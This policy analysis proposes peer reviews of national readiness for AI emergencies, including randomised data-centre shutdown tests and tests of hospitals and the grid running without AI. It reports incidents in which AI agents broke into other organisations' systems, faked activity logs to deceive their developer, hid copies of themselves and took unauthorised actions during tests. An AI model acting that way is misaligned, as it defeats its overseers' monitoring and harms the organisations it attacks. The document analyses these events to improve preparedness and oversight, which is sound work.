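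The OpenAI incident arguably fell outside all three laws. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injuries or deaths. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's report on the faked logs, published later that month, strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI, but the condition about catastrophe remains hard to satisfy.

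California therefore learned about the incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In November the state's attorney general sued the company and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A lawsuit may improve future security, but it comes months too late to help anyone respond.

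A foreign review team might not see the reports that companies do submit. Companies file them confidentially, according to the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also have to send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts both the reports and the summaries from public records requests. It lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list foreign experts as recipients. CalMatters (2025) reported that the office will start producing a summary of incidents in 2027, so visiting reviewers may have to rely on that.

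The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. But the act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was public and the other was not, so lawyers could dispute whether the exemption applied. A review team would need to know whether the AI Office expects providers to report such an event, and who there would read a report that arrived on a weekend.

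China requires faster reporting, though its rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had one hour to report serious incidents. These rules require the victim to report, while SB 53 requires the developer to do so. A country needs both requirements, because two of Anthropic's victims did not know about the intrusions, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose models had attacked it. The United Kingdom requires operators of some essential services to report cyber incidents but does not appear to have a general reporting duty for AI developers.

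### Powers to order a shutdown

The EU has perhaps the clearest legal power over AI models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power is better suited to an unsafe product than to an attack in progress. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside an American company's research network, so withdrawing a model from the European market would not have stopped them.

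Other governments would have to rely on broader powers. Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service that seriously breaks the rules. British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which could probably require a data centre to switch off its machines. A 1934 American law lets the president close communications facilities in war or under threat of war, but it is unclear whether a data centre running AI agents counts as one.

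A legal order also achieves little if nobody can carry it out. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required leading AI companies to maintain a kill switch. SB 53 left out this requirement. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model after the attack because it still controlled the computers the model ran on. Neither a kill switch nor a legal order would reliably stop copies that people had downloaded or that agents had moved to computers elsewhere.

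Officials would also have to know what else a shutdown would stop. If hospitals used a model to schedule operations and a power company used it to dispatch repair crews, switching it off could do more harm than the original fault. A review team could ask for a list of the essential services that depend on each major model, and ask whether their staff have practised working without it. No government appears to have published such a list.

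### No equivalent of GSR Part 7

GSR Part 7 sets out agreed requirements for how a state should prepare for a radiation emergency. Several international bodies assess some aspect of AI, but none has equivalent requirements for AI emergencies.

| Source | What it assesses | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them | Published research, which independent experts summarise |
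| International network of AI safety institutes | How to test AI models | Joint tests by government institutes |
| Hiroshima Process reporting, run by the OECD | How companies and other organisations manage AI risks | Their own answers to a questionnaire |
| OECD incident monitor | AI incidents and hazards around the world | Mainly news reports |
| UNESCO's readiness assessment | Whether a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure support ethical AI | National studies carried out with UNESCO |
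| United Nations scientific panel on AI | Research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects | Published research, which its members review |

UNESCO's assessment looks most like an EPREV because it examines individual countries. But its "readiness" means being ready to adopt AI ethically, and its questions cover topics such as data protection, education and internet access. A country could do well on all of these without having decided who would call an AI company if an emergency happened overnight.

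The Hiroshima questionnaire covers incident management, but companies answer it about themselves, and the OECD does not visit them to check the answers. The OECD's monitor includes an entry for the three Anthropic incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). It can help reviewers choose realistic scenarios, but it does not assess how well any government responded. At the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss policy but do not examine one another's emergency plans.

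The network of safety institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its official name, comes closer to practical work on dangerous behaviour. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but not China. Government testing can find problems. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. A good testing institute may help a country recognise a dangerous model sooner, but its testers do not run the country's power grid or hospitals.

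Researchers have started to fill the gap. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security, drawing on experience with terrorism and pandemics. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, looked at failures that could spread through essential services. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguished degrees of loss of control, which could become something like the IAEA's preparedness categories. Gruetzemacher (2026) found that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is outside human control. He proposes a framework that separates the response, which involves containing the system and neutralising the threat, from earlier work to make infrastructure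 and institutions more resilient.

A team could compile a sensible checklist from this work, but a host that disliked a finding could fairly reply that it had never accepted the requirement. Radiation experts can also compare an expected dose with internationally agreed criteria for evacuating people. There is no agreed equivalent for deciding when to disconnect an AI system, so reviewers would have to rely more on their own judgement than an EPREV team does.

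### Evaluators and auditors inside companies

Outsiders now have much better access to some AI companies than they had a year ago. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

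As in an EPREV, the agreed scope can determine what the evaluators find. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the two non-profits also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Reviewers of emergency readiness would especially want to know about that response. Still, the investigators revealed the message board and the faked logs, neither of which OpenAI had mentioned in its first statement.

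In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. On that occasion the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors before the deadline for the standards.

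Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could profit from stricter rules about who may do this work. The question is still a good one, because an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason not to upset that company. If the companies publish the first audit reports, readers will learn how much the auditors saw.

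### What company reviews can't show about a state

Even an excellent review of a company would cover only part of a country's readiness, much as an OSART mission covers a nuclear power plant but not the evacuation of the surrounding area. Suppose a company's AI agents escape from a test in Varland, the invented country from earlier, and start breaking into hospital computers.

| What Varland needs to know | Could an evaluator inside the company find out? |
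|---|---|
| How soon would the company notice? | Yes, from its monitoring and past incidents |
| Could it stop the agents? | Largely, by testing its controls, though not for copies running elsewhere |
| Would it warn the government? | Partly: the evaluator can check the procedure, but not whether an official would answer |
| Would the hospitals notice the intrusion? | No |
| Could they treat patients without their computers? | No |
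| Who could order the company to shut a model down? | Only how the company would handle an order, not whether officials could agree on one |

Varland needs to be ready even if it has no AI companies of its own. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Germany's readiness for such an event depends on whether the website's owner notices, which office they call, and whether someone there can reach the right person at OpenAI. An evaluator at OpenAI could check only whether the company would answer the call.

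## What a voluntary review of AI emergency readiness could verify

Many people have called for an international AI body modelled on the IAEA. They usually mean the inspectors who check nuclear material, not the visiting experts who carry out an EPREV and ask, for example, whether a hospital could treat contaminated patients. Nobody appears to have proposed an EPREV for AI, so one has to be designed before anyone can tell what it could verify.

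### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested such a body at least three times in 2026. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed linking the US government's AI testing centre with other countries' safety institutes, possibly including China's. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) noted that White House officials had previously indicated they would reject global AI governance.

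In July Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and share AI technology with countries that follow them. This resembles nuclear safeguards, under which states accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that he named aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models. These work in very different ways, so it's unclear from the list what the forum's staff would do when visiting a country.

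Academics and diplomats have made similar calls. Chesterman and Hall (2026) argued for an international AI agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world should govern AI as it has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree by next year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

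The more detailed designs mostly borrow from safeguards. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out an International AI Agency that would grow in phases, starting with the existing network of safety institutes and tests of advanced models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, lists two key ingredients, one of which is access to AI chip supply chains so that inspectors know where the biggest data centres are and can enter them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training and track chips to check compliance. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents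 of 24 IAEA tools, all from the agency's safeguards department.

Critics doubt that IAEA safeguards would work for AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an IAEA for AI without a comparable physical basis would copy the institution but not the source of its knowledge. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru (2026) that such an agency was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. These objections are weaker against peer review, since an EPREV team doesn't measure nuclear material.

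A few proposals are closer to reviews of governments. Belfield discusses a rival plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, modelled on international oversight of aviation, shipping and money laundering. An international organisation would certify how well each country oversees AI, and members could refuse certain imports from countries without a certificate. But researchers don't always separate reviews of governments from technical inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats a list of four institutional models from earlier work that groups the IAEA with the FATF, although safeguards inspectors measure material and FATF evaluators mostly question people.

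Proposals about AI emergencies tend to focus on coordination. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* calls for a treaty organisation with a crisis response mechanism. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a 2024 statement in which experts called for institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. Neither is the same as having foreign experts visit a country to check whether it is ready.

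The nearest thing to a cross-country review is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries from public material (official websites, exercise reports and incident notices). Its criteria include whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have agreed how to coordinate, and whether the country has held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. This method is cheap and needs nobody's permission, but a country can score well on all three criteria without any reviewer having observed its preparations in practice.

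### Three claims about readiness

A government that says it is ready for an AI emergency may mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans exist | Laws, emergency plans, contact lists and interviews | Nobody has tried the plan, or the night shift has never read it |
| A sampled site can perform | A witnessed test there, with measurements the host doesn't control | Another site, or another shift at the same site, fails |
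| The whole country can perform | Random tests from a complete list of sites, and an exercise that connects them | An emergency unlike the one tested |

An EPREV mainly supports the first claim, and its site visits can provide some evidence for the second. Press releases about EPREVs often seem to make the third claim.

The gap between the first two claims is probably wide for AI. In December 2025, 36 experts from governments, companies and research groups met in a closed session in London to discuss how to handle serious AI incidents. One of the sections on the session in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) is headed "Response capacity exists on paper only". The participants did not have to reach a consensus, and they discussed governments' capacity without testing it.

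Many successful site tests would make the third claim look better supported than it is, because an emergency response can fail at any step. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities against different scenarios. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, they judged that 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would defeat the whole response. If each of the 12 worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 54% of the time (0.95^12). Mengesha and colleagues call their ratings preliminary, and no more than two people rated each capability, but the arithmetic applies to any response with many essential steps.

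### Convener, standard and request

Varland, the invented country from earlier, has no leading AI company, but it has 40 data centres that run AI systems, most of them foreign-owned. Its 30 hospitals use a foreign company's model to schedule operations and summarise patients' records, and its grid operator uses the same model to forecast demand and dispatch repair crews. The government wants to know whether it could stop a dangerous system and whether these services would keep running without the model.

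Countries first need a body from which they can request a review. The United Nations has the widest membership, and a Chatham House analysis suggests that the UN's technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. The network of national AI institutes has more technical staff but does not include China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a split that would make a joint body difficult to set up soon. A small secretariat attached to the network looks easier to start with, provided that it accepts requests from any country. It would need to organise visits, not regulate, and could move to the United Nations later.

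The secretariat then needs a standard, which doesn't exist yet. Mengesha and colleagues offer a usable starting point. They define a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing a model or shutting down computing equipment. They sort scenarios into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. Within each class they vary three features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations per class and 32 overall. This range guards against preparing too narrowly for one kind of disaster. For example, 12 of the US government's 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism.

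A list of capabilities becomes a standard when it says how well a country has to do each thing. Varland's reviewers could use these two requirements, among others:

- Within 30 minutes of a government order, a data centre must stop the AI system named in it and every copy running on the site.
- A hospital or grid operator must be able to provide its essential services for 12 hours without its AI systems.

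The times are invented, and experts would have to argue about them for each type of service. Varland has to accept the times before the visit so that it can't later reject an awkward finding by saying it never agreed to the requirement.

The request could follow EPREV by naming a senior official to coordinate and listing everyone who would take part. It should also include written consent from the owners of all 40 data centres. If the government asks for consent only after the team has chosen its sites, an owner with a problem can then refuse.

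### Scope, self-assessment and team

Varland could leave out subjects such as biological attacks, but the two tests would be compulsory in any review. A country that asked for help only with its reporting laws would get useful advice, but it shouldn't be able to call that a readiness review. The government may also exclude military data centres. The team would then publish how many the government had excluded, so that readers don't assume a result for 34 centres covers all 40.

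The list of data centres matters as much as the choice among them. The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a state's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds its framework on that distinction. A team could confirm every detail about 36 listed data centres and still miss four unlisted ones, so it should compare the list with building permits, large electricity connections and news reports. Krawec considers a public database of such open information highly feasible because nobody needs a government's permission to build it. She considers compulsory inventories of data centre hardware much less feasible because no international body can demand them. But Varland could order an inventory under its own law and give it to the reviewers.

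The reviewers would still have less power than safeguards inspectors. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the IAEA may start a special inspection if it considers its information insufficient. A review team that suspected Varland had left out a data centre could only record its suspicion and reasons.

For the self-assessment, officials would rate each capability in each scenario. They would record the size of each gap separately from whether there is a plan to close it, whereas EPREV's six-point scale combines the two. Mengesha and colleagues use a helpful yes-or-no test of whether the government could use a capability within the time the scenario allows. A power to order a shutdown would fail this test if using it required a week of legal work.

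Each data centre would also predict how long its shutdown would take. Reviewers could compare these predictions with the results at the centres they test, a check that has no equivalent in EPREV. If most centres predicted 20 minutes and the tested ones took 50, the predictions from the untested centres would deserve little trust.

The hospitals and the grid operator would list the AI systems they depend on, including those built into software they buy. This list may be the hardest document to produce. The Future Society reports that, after an incident, investigators often can't determine which AI system was involved or where else it is in use.

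The team should have about 12 members, compared with up to eight for an EPREV. AI specialists would be a minority, because they may know how a model could copy itself but not how a hospital ward gives out medicines when its computers fail. The rest would be data centre engineers, people who have run hospitals during computer failures, grid controllers and emergency managers.

### Testing a shutdown

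In the July attack on Hugging Face, people had to stop AI agents that were already at work on other organisations' computers. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, was able to pursue it and ran somewhere that allowed it. He said a real system had met all three conditions that summer (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). Once an attack has started, a government can do little about a system's goals or abilities, but it may be able to cut off the system's access to computers.

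Each evening, the team in Varland chooses the next day's data centres by lot. Two reviewers go to each one and install a harmless program that imitates an AI agent. It runs on the centre's machines and starts several copies of itself elsewhere in the building. A duty official at the ministry then phones the centre and orders it to stop the program, and the reviewers start timing.

The reviewers time how long the official takes to reach somebody, how long the staff take to confirm that the order is genuine, and how long the staff take to find and stop every copy. Each copy sends a signal every few seconds to a computer the reviewers brought with them, so they can tell when it stops without relying on the centre's own records. This is important because the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their activity logs.

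A centre may fail for a mundane reason, such as an outdated telephone number or night staff needing a manager in another time zone to approve the order. Either problem would matter in a real emergency but might not appear in a document.

Passing this test shows only that a centre can handle a fairly easy case. An advanced model might hide its copies better than the program does, or move them to another country. The staff also know that the order is part of an exercise, so they don't have to worry about cutting off a paying customer by mistake. Still, a centre that fails the test would probably fail in a real emergency too.

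### Testing a hospital and the grid without AI

The team picks three of Varland's 30 hospitals at random. At each one, staff run two wards and the surgery schedule without the AI model for a 12-hour night shift. The model keeps running, but only a safety officer can see its output, and she can end the test at any moment. The hospital's safety committee approves the arrangements, and the test excludes intensive care patients.

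Reviewers record how soon each ward has a reliable list of its patients and their medicines, whether staff know where to find the paper forms, and how many operations the hospital would have had to postpone. A test that lasts a whole shift is much more informative than one that lasts an hour, because staff can remember most things for that long, and the backlog may not become dangerous until early morning, when a tired nurse hands over to someone who has not seen the patients.

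The grid operator's controllers forecast demand and dispatch repair crews by hand for 12 hours on a mild Sunday, while the automatic equipment that protects the power lines stays on. This is safe, but a mild Sunday is also when the work is easiest. For a winter storm, the controllers would use a simulator, which can show whether they know what to do but not whether the crews would get through the snow.

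One night, a hospital and the grid operator run their tests together because they depend on the same model, and a real shutdown would affect both at once. Their backup plans may conflict. For example, both might expect help from the same computer contractor, much as Varland's county promised the same buses to two evacuation plans. Separate tests would miss this conflict because the contractor would be free each time.

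These tests show only that the staff on duty at three hospitals coped on the night they were tested. Three hospitals are too few to show that all 30 could cope, or to give a useful estimate of how many could. The team could reasonably accept this limit, because a test at a hospital is much more disruptive than one at a data centre.

### How many data centres to test

Suppose that six of Varland's 40 data centres can't shut down a system in time, and nobody knows which. The team chooses five centres at random. There are 658,008 ways to choose five centres from all 40, and 278,256 ways to choose five from the 34 that work. The chance of missing all six faulty centres is therefore 278,256 ÷ 658,008, or 42%, and the chance of finding at least one is 58%.

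| Centres tested | Chance of finding at least one of the six | Faulty centres there could still be if every test succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | Up to 17 |
| 10 | 85% | Up to 9 |
| 15 | 95% | Up to 5 |
| 40 | 100% | None |

The last column gives the largest number of faulty centres that would still have at least a 5% chance of escaping detection. If five random centres pass, as many as 17 of the 40 could still be faulty. After 15 passes, the team can say with reasonable confidence that no more than five are faulty, which is about the strongest claim about the whole country that a visit of normal length can support.

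These figures hold only if the centres are chosen at random. If Varland picks them and knows which ones are faulty, it can ensure that the team finds no faults, whether the team visits five centres or 34. Compromises help less than they seem to. If Varland picks three good centres and the team draws two others by lot, the chance of finding a fault is 30%. If the team draws all five by lot, but from a list that omits four of the faulty centres, the chance is 26%.

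If centres learn two months ahead that they have been drawn for review, they can fix their problems and practise. This makes those centres safer, but their results can't then be used to judge the others. If all 40 centres are told instead that any of them might be drawn, each has a reason to prepare, so the results can help show how ready the others are.

A team of 12 would have time to test 15 centres. Sending two reviewers to each centre for a day takes 30 person-days. Sending three reviewers to each of three hospitals for a day takes nine more, and the grid takes three, for a total of 42. With four and a half days for fieldwork, the team has 54 person-days, which leaves 12 for interviews. An EPREV team of eight would have only 36 person-days in the same period, which is not enough.

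### Findings, publication and follow-up

The reviewers could still make recommendations and suggestions, as in EPREV, but they would report each test result as measured. Varland may correct factual errors, for example by pointing out that a centre's clock was wrong, but it may not have a result removed or turn a failure into a suggestion. The team writes down what counts as a pass before the first test, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

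Data centre owners will be more willing to take part if the government promises not to fine them for failing the review. The EU's code of practice for AI companies offers a precedent, since it does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. An owner who then refuses to fix the fault should eventually lose the protection from fines.

Under EPREV's rules, a host can keep the whole report private. In Varland's review, one page would become public in every case. It would give the number of centres on the list, the number excluded, who chose the sites, how many passed and the date. For example:

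> Plans exist for both functions the team tested. Thirteen of 15 data centres chosen at random stopped the test program within 30 minutes. Two of three hospitals maintained essential services for 12 hours. The team did not test military sites or a winter emergency.

The team could withhold the names of the two failing centres and the details of their faults until the owners have fixed the problems. An attacker could use those details, but is unlikely to learn much from the totals.

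An EPREV follow-up comes two to four years after the mission, which is too long for software that companies replace several times a year. Varland's follow-up would take place after 12 months. The team would retest the two centres that failed and draw five new ones, because the first result suggests that other centres have the same fault. It would close a finding about performance only after a successful test, not on confidence that the work will be done. It could still close a finding about a missing regulation by reading the new text.

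### Objections

Governments will worry about secrecy, especially if the experts come from a rival country, but the reviewers don't need to see much. They can time a shutdown without access to a model's internal settings, a customer's data or the centre's security system. Varland could also refuse individual experts, but not so many that only friendly ones are left. Rivals have accepted far more intrusive visits. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, an experiment that Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* offers as an inspiration for AI. But both governments wanted a treaty at the time. IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a more modest step, a formal channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents, which may be as much as they would accept now.

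Private ownership is a more practical obstacle. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) notes that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A government can invite foreign experts into its ministries, but it can't promise them access to privately owned buildings. It could make access a condition of data centres' permits or public contracts. Companies also accept outside reviews when they find them useful, as nuclear plant operators do through their own association. If most owners in Varland still refused, that would be a worrying sign about the government's influence over them, although an owner who refuses a review might well obey an emergency order.

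Only a few countries have companies that build the most advanced models. A review of Latvia's AI readiness would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, but Latvia has hospitals and a power grid, and could lose an AI service it depends on. The continuity test is therefore relevant nearly everywhere. GSR Part 7 similarly has a category for countries near another country's reactor. But if the United States and China stay out, shutdown tests elsewhere will reveal little about whether anyone could stop the most capable systems where their developers run them.

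Varland can't control everything it needs to test, because its hospitals' model runs abroad and a foreign government could switch it off. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly withdrew two of its models after a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access, according to SiliconANGLE. A hospital outside the United States that relied on one of them would have had to manage without it, even though nothing had gone wrong with the model. This is a good reason to do the continuity test. For the shutdown test, Varland could at least telephone the foreign provider at night to see who answers. It would be harder to test what the two governments would do next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident is serious enough to need international coordination, and proposed its own.

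Systems change between visits, so a good result can quickly go out of date. A hospital may replace its scheduling model a month after the team leaves and discover that its paper forms no longer match the new one. Some of what the tests measure changes more slowly, such as whether the ministry has the right telephone numbers and whether nurses have practised on paper. Frequent reviews by foreign experts would be too expensive, but Varland could repeat the tests itself every few months using the same program and rules, and the foreign team could later check a sample of the results. The public page should also expire, perhaps 18 months after the visit.

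The most serious risk is false reassurance. A minister may shorten the public page to "foreign experts found that Varland is ready", and people may stop worrying about things nobody tested. Canada's organisers left the scope out of their own summary of an EPREV, and high scores in health reviews did not predict which countries would do well against COVID-19. Careful wording helps only a little, since few people will read it. The team could refuse to give an overall verdict, so the minister has nothing simple to quote, and could publicly correct any official who claimed more than the tests showed. Some false reassurance would remain, but a government that has never been tested can also reassure its public, usually with less evidence.

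### Three versions compared

The secretariat could offer a plain copy of EPREV, the review designed for Varland, or membership of a group of countries that have promised to review one another.

| | Copy of EPREV | Review with random tests | Reciprocal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is reviewed | Countries that ask | Countries that ask | Every member, on a fixed schedule |
| Who chooses the sites | The host and the team together | Chance, from a checked list | Chance, from a checked list |
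| Plans exist | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| A sampled site can perform | Only if the host agrees to a test | Supported | Supported |
| The whole country can perform | Not supported | Partly, for the functions tested | Partly, for every member |
| Main difficulty | The host can steer the team away from faults | Fewer countries may ask | Governments have to agree to it first |

A review modelled on EPREV would be the quickest to set up and would be worth having. Many countries have no plan for an AI emergency, and experienced reviewers can point that out without testing anything. The review would also bring together officials from the health, energy and technology ministries. But once a country has written its plans, another review based on documents and interviews adds much less.

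Random tests cost more and may embarrass the host. They are still a much smaller demand than the random reviews of nuclear plants that governments rejected in 2011, because Varland decides whether to be reviewed and only the data centres the team visits are chosen at random. If both versions of the review had the same name, some governments would prefer the one without random tests, so the secretariat should give them different names.

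Neither voluntary version can show how prepared countries are in general, because countries that volunteer may differ from those that don't. A reciprocal duty to host reviews and supply experts removes this problem within the group. Suppose 12 countries agree that each will host a review every four years, which makes three reviews a year. If each review needs 12 experts, each country supplies three experts a year. These experts know their own country will also be reviewed, which gives them a reason to be fair and perhaps also to be lenient. Random tests with fixed pass marks limit how lenient they can be.

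The duty would bind members only as long as they wanted to stay in the group. A country that refused its review could lose access to the others' full reports, which is a mild penalty compared with losing the right to land aircraft. The countries that matter most might never join. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technical methods of verification. Some of those institutes already test models jointly, so they could try a shutdown test in two or three of their own countries before asking anyone to sign an agreement. Aviation and shipping also had years of voluntary assessments before governments made them compulsory.
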